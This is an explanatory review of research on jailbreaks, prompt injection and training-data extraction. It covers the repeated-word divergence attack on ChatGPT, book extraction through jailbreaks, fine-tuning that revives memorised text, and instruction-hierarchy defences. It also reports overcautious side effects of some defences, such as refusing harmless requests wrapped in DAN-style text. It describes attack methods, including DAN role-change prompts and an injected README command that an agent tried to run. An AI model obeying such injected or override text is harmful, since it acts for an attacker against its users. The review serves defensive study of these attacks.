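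In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether the same prompts defeat different models. They started with 75 small base models, three pre-trained on each of 25 datasets. Models pre-trained on the same dataset differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on all 150 resulting models.

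Two models with the same base failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate training runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the data also differed. When two models came from different training runs on the same data, the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective on both in just 27% of comparisons.

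The particular jailbreaks that work on a model depend partly on accidents of pre-training, which neither the data nor the safety training explains. The attacks may still have a common cause, even if different models are vulnerable to different prompts. But a direction or a set of prompts found in one model may reveal little about another, and most of the causal evidence for role confusion comes from gpt-oss-20b. Chang and colleagues' main results come from models of only a billion parameters, far smaller than those that companies deploy.

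A correlation of 0.811 may also overstate how much the separate runs share. Some templates work well on every model, and some requests are hard for any model to refuse, so any two models will agree to some extent. On the prompts where the researchers could subtract these general effects, the difference between models with the same base and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

### Noticing an injection and obeying it

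Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) developed TaskTracker to detect when a model has abandoned the user's task for an attacker's. It looks for changes in the model's hidden states when the model reads outside text. According to Russinovich, its linear probes detect this "task drift" almost perfectly, even on kinds of data they weren't trained on.

Detecting an injection and predicting whether the model will follow it are different tasks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), both of the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals on two open-weight models from 2026. They used 2,000 injections per model and measured how well each signal distinguished successful attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs and, separately, failed attacks from the same harmless inputs.

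PIShield, a probe trained to recognise that an injection is present, detected failed attacks better than successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.898 and 0.637 on the Qwen model. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's instruction, detected successful attacks better, with an AUROC of 0.949 against 0.691 for failed ones. An adapted version of the role probes also detected successful attacks better, with 0.822 against 0.631 on Qwen and a smaller difference on Google's Gemma.

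Plausibly, the model recognises and rejects blatant injections more easily than subtle ones, so subtle ones have more effect. But successful and failed attacks also differed in wording and length, and Gupta and Tembey did not test whether changing the signals changed the model's behaviour.

*BASIS* (2026) also separated whether an injection is present from whether it succeeds. Its probe for the presence of an injection had an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models tested. Among the attacks, however, the same probe's score predicted which would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

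Models can state that they have noticed an attack and still comply with it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) examined 634 turns in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had encountered an injection and a probe had detected the exposure. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

This resembles the role-play jailbreak in *HARC*, where the harmfulness signal stayed intact but the model still complied. In both cases, some part of the network represents the problem without stopping the behaviour. This pattern is a promising candidate for a shared mechanism, but the jailbreak result concerns signals for harmfulness and refusal, while the injection result concerns exposure to an untrusted command. Researchers would have to show that the same circuit fails to act on both.

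### Comparing the attacks in one model

Ye and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they applied one set of probes to jailbreaks and injections in gpt-oss-20b. Different probe scores predicted success for the two attacks. Jailbreaks succeeded when forged text scored high on "CoTness", or resemblance to the model's reasoning, while ordinary injections succeeded when a command scored high on "Userness", or resemblance to the user's text. When the researchers combined the two by adding forged reasoning to a planted command, the command averaged 51% Userness and the forgery 84% CoTness. All these cases can reasonably be described as the model misidentifying a passage's source. This refines the authority account, because a model may follow the ranking of sources and still obey a third party's command that it has misattributed to the user.

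The description doesn't extend to harmful requests disguised as stories. Ye and colleagues suggest that many-shot jailbreaks might fit it, though they haven't tested this. A forged passage's CoTness rises as the passage goes on, and they think hundreds of invented exchanges could build up confusion in the same way.

A better comparison, which none of these studies made, would measure the internal signals for role, harmfulness and refusal in one model, using ordinary injections and jailbreaks that don't impersonate anyone. It would then suppress each signal in turn to see which attacks weakened.

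None of them covers training data extraction either. Researchers could run the existing probes while prompting a model to continue a memorized news article, and check whether any of the scores predict recitation. They could also steer hidden states towards "tool" or towards refusal and see whether the model still produces the article. If it refused, they would still need to test whether steering had affected its access to the memorized text or only made it decline to repeat it.

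## Whether extracting training data requires overriding the model

For now, the best evidence about what causes extraction is what attackers have to do to achieve it. If they always have to get a model to break a rule, extraction is a jailbreak with an unusual target. If a model sometimes outputs memorized text without breaking any rule, extraction has at least one cause that jailbreaks don't share.

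### Stored text and output text

Memorized text is stored in a model's weights, and extracting it means getting the model to output it. As Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, extraction requires memorization, but a model may store text that nobody manages to extract.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, a paper that came out two years before their work on adaptive attacks, define two kinds of memorization. Gen(p) stands for the text a model generates from a prompt p:

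- A training passage x is extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt p such that Gen(p) = x.
- A training passage x is discoverably memorized if it follows some text p in the training data, and Gen(p) = x.

Memorized training data is extractable if an attacker can get it without knowing what the training data contain, and discoverable if a tester can get it by prompting the model with the real beginning of each passage. Neither definition involves a rule or a refusal. On GPT-Neo 6B, a base model, an attack with random prompts recovered just over a third of the passages that a discoverability test had found, plus 618 that the test had missed.

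Researchers usually count a match only if it is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, long. To set this threshold, Nasr and colleagues compared the large training datasets with news articles written after those datasets were made. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe.

Long matches are strong evidence because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a passage a probability of 0.5, which is already high. It would produce a particular 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion tries. At 0.9 per token, the chance is about 0.5%, and at 0.99 it is about 61%. A model that reproduces 50 tokens exactly must have given almost all of them a probability close to 1.

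A model that outputs a passage hasn't necessarily memorized it if the prompt supplied the passage. Cooper gives the example of a prompt that quotes the first sentence of a Harry Potter novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, which the chatbot can do without having memorized anything.

### Extraction with no rule to break

Nasr and colleagues first tested nine open models whose training data are public. They prompted each model with random five-token fragments of Wikipedia, collected a billion tokens of output and searched the training data for matches. Roughly 0.1% to 1% of the output tokens belonged to memorized sequences of 50 tokens or more. Each model produced between several hundred thousand and nearly three million different memorized sequences, and larger models tended to produce more. With far more prompting, GPT-Neo 6B produced nearly a gigabyte of training text, which the researchers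 estimate took up about 10% of the model's capacity.

These were base models, so the attackers had no refusal to get past, and the prompts contained no instructions. The models continued a piece of text, and sometimes the most likely continuation was one they had stored.

A fine-tuned model can also output training text without being overridden. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B, an open chat model, only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then wrote questions and answers that closely resembled examples from its own fine-tuning. The prompt contained no request for it to refuse. Memorized text can therefore come from later stages of training as well as from pre-training.

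Barbero and colleagues used a looser standard than 50 matching tokens. They had another model score how similar two texts were in meaning and counted scores above 0.95 as matches. One output repeated a multiple-choice maths question but changed some of the wrong answers. It scored 0.986 for meaning but 0.699 on a comparison of characters, for which the usual cutoff is 0.9. Scoring by meaning is a reasonable way to judge whether a competitor could reuse the examples for training, but it doesn't show that the model recalled them word for word. The attack also requires control over the markers, which companies don't normally give users of closed models.

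### The divergence attack on ChatGPT

ChatGPT at first seemed to leak almost nothing. When Nasr and colleagues tried their random prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, only 0.02% of the output tokens matched known web text, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related non-conversational model.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. A chat model receives the attacker's text as a user's message and then starts a reply, so the attacker can't make it continue from the middle of a sentence. The model may also decline to recite. Only the second resembles following a rule, and even a refusal could be hard to recognise. When asked to continue a memorised passage about the BBC, ChatGPT apologised that the user hadn't provided complete information.

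The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It did so several hundred times before "diverging" into unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some was training data, including poems, computer code and people's contact details. With $200 worth of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times as often as it did in normal use and three times as often as the base model. (OpenAI hadn't released the true base model, so the comparison was presumably with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.)

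Next, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while the instruct model completed 75%. Chat training had left the text in the weights and mainly changed which prompts produced it.

The attack is now obsolete. Nasr and colleagues reported it to OpenAI 90 days before publishing, and it didn't work on any other production model they tested. It is still the most puzzling case of extraction to classify, because the request was harmless and the model leaked the data by failing to carry it out.

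### Repetition mistaken for a beginning

In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to how models detect the start of a text. In an attention layer, each token draws information from itself and the tokens before it, in shares that add up to 1. Tokens tend to draw a very large share from the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently.

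The sink forms in two steps. The first attention layer marks the opening token, and then one or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's hidden state. Later layers attend to the token because of those values.

The first layer of Llama 2 identifies the opening token indirectly. Most tokens attend mainly to other tokens, but the opening token can attend only to itself because nothing precedes it. The last token in a long run of copies is in almost the same situation, because nearly every token it can attend to is identical to it. If 20 tokens of instructions precede 1,000 copies of a word and attention is spread evenly, the instructions receive 20/1,020 of it, or about 2%. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the word alone.

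The model therefore marks the repeated words as if each began a new text, and its output goes wrong. Creating a sink took from about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 to 4,000 in an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.

Yona and colleagues also built a patch for this fault. It copies the responsible neuron's value at the second token, where no sink should form, to every later position. In their examples, the patched model went on repeating the word. Scores on five standard tests changed by less than two percentage points in each of three models. A filter for repeated words would be easier to build, but it would miss certain mixtures of different words that the researchers found set off the same neurons.

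The explanation is good but incomplete, because Yona and colleagues say they don't know how attention sinks lead to the release of training data. Their one example from a model with public training data paraphrases a web page instead of copying it. They also studied small open models, so the claim that the same fault caused ChatGPT's divergence is an inference. Nasr and colleagues had guessed at a similar explanation, that repetition might act like the special marker that separates documents in pre-training. A model learns to ignore everything before that marker, so it would start a new document with no topic to guide it.

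Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, found a signal that comes between the divergence and the leak. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token by its entropy,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every possible token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. They gave Llama 2 70B 500 prompts asking it to repeat something, and it stopped repeating in 78% of cases. When it went on to recite memorized text, a sustained spike in entropy came first. Other outputs sometimes had raised entropy too, but not as high or for as long.

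The researchers then searched, without using any training data, for short strings of tokens that would keep entropy high. Up to 22.2% of Llama 2 70B's responses to these strings contained a verbatim match. The base model had no refusals to override, so high entropy alone was enough to bring out stored text. This could help explain why ChatGPT leaked more after diverging than the related model with fewer safeguards did, although the prompts differed too much for a fair comparison. But a spike in entropy can't be necessary for every kind of extraction, because entropy is probably low when a model continues a famous passage from its opening lines.

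### Asking for a book

Extracting training data from commercial models doesn't always require a trick. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe trying to recover 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book.

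Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that makes random changes to the spelling and formatting of a request until one version works. They then measured the share of each book's words that the model had reproduced in order, counting only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

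| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest block | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Extraction worked unusually well for this book. Claude also reproduced *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* almost in full, but most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so they warn against ranking the models by these figures.

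GPT-4.1's 4.0% in particular is a poor measure of how much it had stored, because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again from the opening sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. The model also sometimes accepted a request that it had refused earlier.

Gemini and Grok did have some safeguards. After a while, Gemini returned empty replies with a notice about a filter against reciting copyrighted material, and the researchers had to change their settings and wording to avoid it. Grok refused to continue *1984* after 23 requests. But Gemini's filter acted on text the model was already producing, so evading it was separate from getting Gemini to recite.

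Google and xAI presumably didn't want their models to recite novels, so compliance may have been a safety failure, as it is in a jailbreak. But the models would have failed to refuse an open request, with no attempt to override the refusal. Theories about story framing and forged authority are needed to explain jailbreaks that do more than ask plainly for something forbidden.

### Fine-tuning that revives recall

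An attacker who can fine-tune a model can change its weights instead of searching for the right prompt. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages in a given author's style. They then gave the models summaries of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced passages by other authors verbatim. The longest unbroken match in the study was more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the study's 81 books.

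Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct comparison, because its developer released both the base and instruction-trained versions. Liu and colleagues measured the share of a book covered by matches of five or more words. Coverage reached 92.0% for the base model, with one match of 2,680 words. For the instruction-trained version, coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. They conclude that later training hides memorized text without removing it.

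Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT and book studies, objects strongly to the five-word measure. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 outputs for every excerpt, which produced about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and they counted a match anywhere in the book. The summaries in the prompts also gave the model the names, events and some of the wording of each passage, so it could reassemble short phrases without having memorized the book. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched more than 20 words in a row from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

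The paper now includes figures that support much of this criticism. In the tests on authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, 76.6% of the covered words came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from matches of 50 or more. Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* was one exception. Matches of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's outputs covered 68.9% of the book.

To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, Liu and colleagues also scored books against outputs generated for unrelated books. Coverage averaged 11.1%, compared with 48.5% in the tests on other authors, so common phrases can't account for most of it. But this control used summaries of the wrong books, so it can't measure how many matches come from wording in the right summary. Cooper's proposed control, which uses books published after the models' training, would detect matches from both common phrases and the summary's wording.

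The dispute over how much the models recited matters a great deal for copyright lawsuits but less here, because Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal large amounts of memorized text. The fine-tuning data contained no copy of the passages the models recited, so the models must have stored them earlier.

It is less clear what the fine-tuning removed. If it only weakened refusals, machine-written stories should have worked about as well as real novels. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on each and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's, but machine-written stories produced almost no long matches in GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on text the model has seen before reconnects it to what it has stored. Cooper points out that the other two models still produced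 matches of 64 and 90 words after training on the machine-written stories, and that real literary prose may change a model in other ways. Even so, refusal training is probably not the only thing that keeps models from reproducing stored text.

### Two parts of an extraction

Extraction needs stored text and a way to elicit it. Researchers have changed each while keeping the other nearly the same. ChatGPT and its instruct relative had stored the same passages but completed 3.5% and 75% of them, respectively, so the difference lay in elicitation. Ahmed and colleagues changed what was stored by trying their usual procedure on a novel published after all four models had finished training. It failed at the first step on every model, even with up to 10,000 jailbreak attempts allowed on Claude and GPT-4.1. A jailbreak can help extract only text that the model has already stored.

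Extracting training data requires something like a jailbreak only when the model has a safeguard against reciting it. Base models have none, and Gemini and Grok recited long passages in reply to a plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers jailbroke them with a method developed for ordinary jailbreaks.

Someone who thinks these attacks share a cause could answer that jailbreaks have the same two parts, since a model can't explain how to make a dangerous chemical unless it learned the chemistry in training. For dangerous facts, the difference between jailbreaks and training data extraction is partly one of degree.

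But extraction depends on much more specific stored content. To recite page 40 of a novel, a model needs the exact words of that page. It could lose those words and still write novels, discuss this one and summarise its plot. Developers can therefore try to change what the model stores, for example by removing duplicates from the training data.

### Whether divergence was a jailbreak

The divergence attack is a hard case for this analysis. It extracted memorized text from ChatGPT, a guarded model, so on this analysis the elicitation should resemble a jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests related to extracting training data, though little is known about how gpt-3.5-turbo was trained. If gpt-3.5-turbo was trained similarly, the attack had the effect of a jailbreak, because it got the model to produce what its developer had trained it to withhold.

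The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT worked quite differently. The user didn't claim any authority, tell a story or give a reason for breaking a rule. The lack of a reason isn't decisive, since random spelling changes don't give Claude a reason to recite *1984* either. Whether the model did as it was asked matters more. Claude was asked to continue the book and complied once its refusal failed. Nobody asked ChatGPT for training data; the user asked it to repeat a word, which it did for a while before breaking down. Better judgement about harmful requests wouldn't have helped, because the request was harmless, and neither would a better ranking of instructions, because the user was entitled to make it.

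The context account fits better, since a strange context did displace trained behaviour. But in its strong form it attributes the failure to shallow safety training, and Yona and colleagues found the same confusion over repeated words in Llama 1 and Llama 2 base models. The fault they describe is in how a network recognises the start of a text, and it is present before any training to make the model an assistant.

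Elicitation can therefore resemble a jailbreak only if the model has a guard, but having a guard isn't enough. An attacker can get a guarded model to comply with a request it should refuse, as Ahmed and colleagues did, or can make it malfunction until it stops following requests at all. These two attacks should need different remedies. The patch for repeated words ought to prevent this kind of malfunction, but leave the stored text in place and ordinary jailbreaks as effective as before. Yona and colleagues checked that the patched models still performed well on general tests, but they didn't try jailbreaks or other ways of extracting the text.

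## Whether training against one attack protects against the others

Trying jailbreaks on the patched models would have been an easy way to learn more about causes. Researchers can also apply the removal test to training. They train a model to resist one class of attack, leave another out, and measure how well the model resists each. If it also resists the class left out of training, the defence transfers.

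### Hierarchy training without jailbreaks

Wallace and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same general tasks and gave one copy extra examples of the instruction hierarchy. In some examples the instructions agreed. For these, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. In others, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and the researchers usually trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

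The training conflicts included prompt injection and system prompt extraction. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks, injections through tools other than a web browser, and attempts to extract passwords. The trained copy resisted all the omitted attacks better than the other copy, and its resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%. Only the trained copy had seen the hierarchy examples, so they almost certainly caused the improvement, though it is less clear what the model learned from them.

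The jailbreaks in this test were in the system message, which the model was trained to prioritize over all other sources. If the model had learned only to rank sources, the jailbreaks should have worked about as well as before, or slightly better. They worked less well, so the model must have learned something else too.

The model may have learned what attacks look like. In some of the training conflicts, a user tells the model that it is now "DAN", and the correct response is a refusal. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was one of the best-known jailbreaks of the time. The training data therefore contained the opening of a typical jailbreak, though without a harmful request after it. A model could learn from this to refuse whenever such text is present, regardless of where it appears or what follows it.

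The trained model's mistakes fit this explanation. It refused harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak text more often than the other copy did. An example of such a request would be a user pasting in a page of DAN-style text and then asking for a banana bread recipe. Wallace and colleagues reported no such increase in refusals for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The extra refusals seem to depend more on the jailbreak text than on the request.

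Distrusting strangely presented requests is reasonable, but it lowers the success rate of known jailbreaks without making the model better at judging authority or harm. So although the protection did transfer, this is weak evidence that injections and jailbreaks share a cause.

### Making refusal a losing strategy

Guo and colleagues designed *IH-Challenge* so that a model couldn't do well by refusing anything suspicious. Each training task has a rule in a higher-ranked message, a blank for an attack in a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the response. The rules are simple, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, so a failure should mean that the model obeyed the wrong source rather than that the task was too hard.

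A second model, with no safety guardrails, fills in the blank. It drafts an attack, tries it on the model in training, sees whether the response passes the check, and revises the draft until it runs out of tries. The attacks get harder as the model in training improves. In one group of tasks, refusing counts as a failure. For example, the system message contains a secret PIN, and the user asks for a made-up PIN for testing. The attacker words the request to sound forbidden, but the model should supply the made-up PIN.

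The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks with reinforcement learning and compared it with the original:

| Measure | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test (share resisted) | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public injection test (share resisted) | 88% | 91% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a written safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
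| Tasks that human attackers broke | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score on the internal injection test is impressive because the attacks are designed to make an agent send malicious emails and do other harm, which is very different from leaving out the word "kiwi". However, the test uses a fixed set of attacks, and the score on the public test rose by only three percentage points.

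The human attackers could revise their attempts, and a shared bounty of $510 on most tasks gave them good reason to try hard. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, but still broke fewer of the trained model's tasks. This is good evidence that the training didn't just teach the model to recognise a fixed list of attacks. But the tasks came from *IH-Challenge* itself, so we can't learn much about transfer from this result. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train another model to attack the improved one, and the attacking model's success rate gradually climbed.

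They also repeated the defensive training without the tasks that penalise refusal. Average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7% and the safety score from 95.7% to 97.4%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Refusing more can explain much of this model's advantage in robustness and safety. The result of the full training is more convincing because the model became safer without becoming less helpful in the safety tests, although its ordinary chat responses got somewhat worse.

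### What the written policy contributes

The injection results needed no addition to the system message, but the fall in unsafe behaviour was measured with a written safety policy in it. With this policy, the trained model did better than the original model did with or without it.

The policy turns a harmful request into an ordinary conflict between instructions, so the result doesn't show that the refusals already trained into the weights became harder to overcome. Researchers would have to compare both versions of the model with no policy in the context to find that out. The safety test also used difficult conversations typical of ChatGPT, which aren't necessarily jailbreaks.

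An experiment with open models shows more clearly what the policy does. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained five models on 7,192 examples with no safety content. In half of them, the user contradicts the system message over something trivial. The system message may ask for at least eight highlighted sections, for instance, while the user asks for no special formatting. The researchers then tested jailbreaks from a benchmark called WildJailbreak and injections from Tensor Trust, a game in which a user's message tries to override the system prompt. These are the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B, with each row adding something to the one above:

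| Set-up | Jailbreaks | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | 86.7% | 55.9% |
| Safety policy in the system message | 70.5% | 56.2% |
| Reminder to put the system message first | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| Training on conflicts | 41.3% | 32.6% |

The policy reduced jailbreaks by 16 percentage points but didn't reduce injections, unsurprisingly, since it doesn't mention them. Training on conflicts then greatly reduced both. The model still complied with 97.6% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, compared with 99.2% before the training, so a general increase in refusals can't explain the result. Practice with conflicts also mattered, since a version trained only on instructions that agree had a jailbreak rate of 58.0%.

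This is the best evidence from training for the authority account. A model trained to resolve conflicting formatting instructions became better at resisting both attacks, without seeing an example of either. Zheng and colleagues conclude that safety is a special case of instruction conflict. That goes too far, because the written policy was the only instruction that harmful requests conflicted with. On another set of tests, for compliance with OpenAI's rules, the policy and the reminder together raised Qwen3-8B's score from 74.3% to 86.6%, and training added only another three points.

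The other models mostly followed the same pattern, with two exceptions. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the policy alone raised the jailbreak rate from 29.7% to 37.3%, perhaps because the policy ends by describing the model as "first and foremost" a helpful assistant. In Phi-4-mini-reasoning, training reduced jailbreaks but raised the injection rate from 39.5% to 57.9%. That model was originally trained for mathematics, and its score on Tensor Trust's legitimate requests rose from 33.3% to 71.7%, so it had probably become better at following instructions in general, including the attacker's.

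Needing a written policy is hardly a drawback for a company running a chatbot, since it can put one in the system message, which it controls. But the gain then depends on that policy, which hierarchy training doesn't supply.

### Secrets in the context and text in the weights

Neither OpenAI study tests training data extraction, because the system prompts, passwords and PINs that attackers tried to recover were all in the model's context.

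One of the *IH-Challenge* tasks comes closer. The system message tells the model never to output a phone number, email address or US social security number for any person or company, even if it is public. A model that recalled a company's real phone number from its training data would fail, but so would a model that invented one, because the rule covers any text in the right format. The task therefore rewards the model for withholding such text when told to, whether or not it has memorized any.

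Such training could still reduce some leaks. A model that obeys the system message more reliably should also be better at following a rule there against reciting books. An easy test would be to give both versions of GPT-5-Mini the openings of well-known articles, with and without a rule against reciting them, and compare how much they recite. If the training helped only when the rule was present, the result would match the one for harmful requests.

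### Teaching roles without teaching attacks

A model trained on attacks may memorize kinds of attack instead of learning whom to obey. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* by using training examples that hardly resemble attacks. Each example contains two text-processing commands that operate on each other. The system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should treat the user's command as text and put it inside the tags.

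The researchers built 9,544 such examples from 99 commands and trained two open models on them. They scored each model by dividing its performance on tasks with a conflict by its performance on the same tasks without one. A model that succeeds 80% of the time without a conflict and 40% of the time with one would score 50%. The average score rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it.

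The tests included instructions injected into tool results. In one case, Qwen was acting as an agent and had to analyse a software repository whose README file contained a command to install something. Before the training, it tried to run the installer. Afterwards, it summarised the repository and asked the user before running the installer. The training examples contained no README files, tools or malicious commands, so the model had probably learned something general about treating lower-ranked text as material to work on.

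This supports the authority account's explanation of injection, but not its explanation of jailbreaks. The safety tests covered access controls and protected information, which are again rules written into the context. Chen and colleagues also used no adaptive attacks. In a few cases the models scored above 100%, meaning they did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness.

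### Marking the role of every token

Another way to teach roles is to build them into the model's input. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave each role its own list of numbers and added it to the numbers for every token with that role:

e(x, r) = E_token(x) + E_role(r).

Here x is the token and r is its role: system, user, data or output. ASIDE, which rotates the numbers for data tokens, uses the same basic idea, but here training determines what the mark looks like. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with and without these role embeddings on three sets of data. The first contained ordinary chats, the second emphasised following system prompts, and the third included injection and system prompt extraction attacks. None contained jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks that each model resisted, first without role embeddings and then with them:

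| Training data | Injection | System prompt extraction | Collected jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 50.2% → 74.6% | 70.5% → 97.5% | 25.8% → 33.1% | 2% → 2% |
| System prompts | 48.9% → 72.3% | 69.5% → 90.3% | 35.9% → 36.9% | 0% → 2% |
| Attacks | 77.5% → 82.6% | 80.8% → 91.9% | 35.5% → 41.0% | 2% → 4% |

Role embeddings helped a lot against injection and system prompt extraction, a little against jailbreaks collected from the internet, and hardly at all against adaptive jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues hadn't expected them to help against adaptive jailbreaks, since the training data contained no jailbreaks and an attacker can tailor the attack to the model. The embeddings did help against automatically refined injections, raising resistance from 39.9% to 57.2% in the model trained on ordinary chats. The contrast between injections and jailbreaks is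 only suggestive, because the programs that refined them weren't equally strong.

The experiment without role embeddings roughly repeats Wallace and colleagues' work on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, since the attack data followed their recipe. The model trained on attacks resisted far more injections than the one trained on system prompts, but about the same share of jailbreaks (35.5% against 35.9%), so the transfer that Wallace and colleagues found didn't appear.

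This may be because Wu and colleagues started from a base model and fine-tuned it mainly on ordinary conversations, so it presumably had little safety training. A model that has never learned to refuse requests for phishing emails won't refuse one just because it knows who wrote it. If so, hierarchy training can strengthen refusals only in a model that already has them, which would mean that refusal has to be learned separately.

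### Defences built only for injection

The defences StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in data. StruQ puts the user's instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, marked with reserved tokens, and fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contain planted instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a response to the user's instruction over a response to the planted one.

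Researchers don't appear to have published tests of either defence on jailbreaks. Both would probably do little to stop them, as would a separate command channel, because a jailbreak arrives in the part of the input that the model is trained to follow.

Even among prompt injections, training against some attacks doesn't fully protect against others. *SecAlign* (2024) reports an attack success rate of zero on a benchmark of tool results, which are very different from its training data. But StruQ and SecAlign were both stronger against commands at the end of the data, where the training examples had put them, than against commands at the start. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained by StruQ's method resisted 99.2% of injections placed at the end, but only 82.9% when the attacker put text at both ends. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025)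 tested StruQ and SecAlign on a wider range of tasks and found them less effective than their developers had reported. If a defence depends on where in the data a command appears, it has at best partly removed the cause of injection, so its failure to stop jailbreaks wouldn't prove that jailbreaks have a different cause.

*SecAlign* tested whether a long series of examples, as in many-shot jailbreaking, would strengthen injections. The examples didn't raise the success rate, even against a model with no defence. On the context account, they should have helped, since they make jailbreaks steadily more effective. The injections may have had little room to improve, but it seems more likely that the model already tended to follow instructions and didn't need the examples.

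### From jailbreaks to injection

The reverse experiment would train a model to resist jailbreaks and then test it on injection. Published results of this kind are hard to find, whether for ordinary refusal training or for Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Circuit Breakers might stop an injected request for malware, but an injected command to forward the user's inbox probably wouldn't trigger it.

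There is more evidence about reasoning, which developers don't aim at any one attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer before answering, without training them against the attacks. In one test, a model looked up an answer on a web page that also contained commands to output the word "COMPROMISED". The more the model reasoned, the less often it obeyed those commands.

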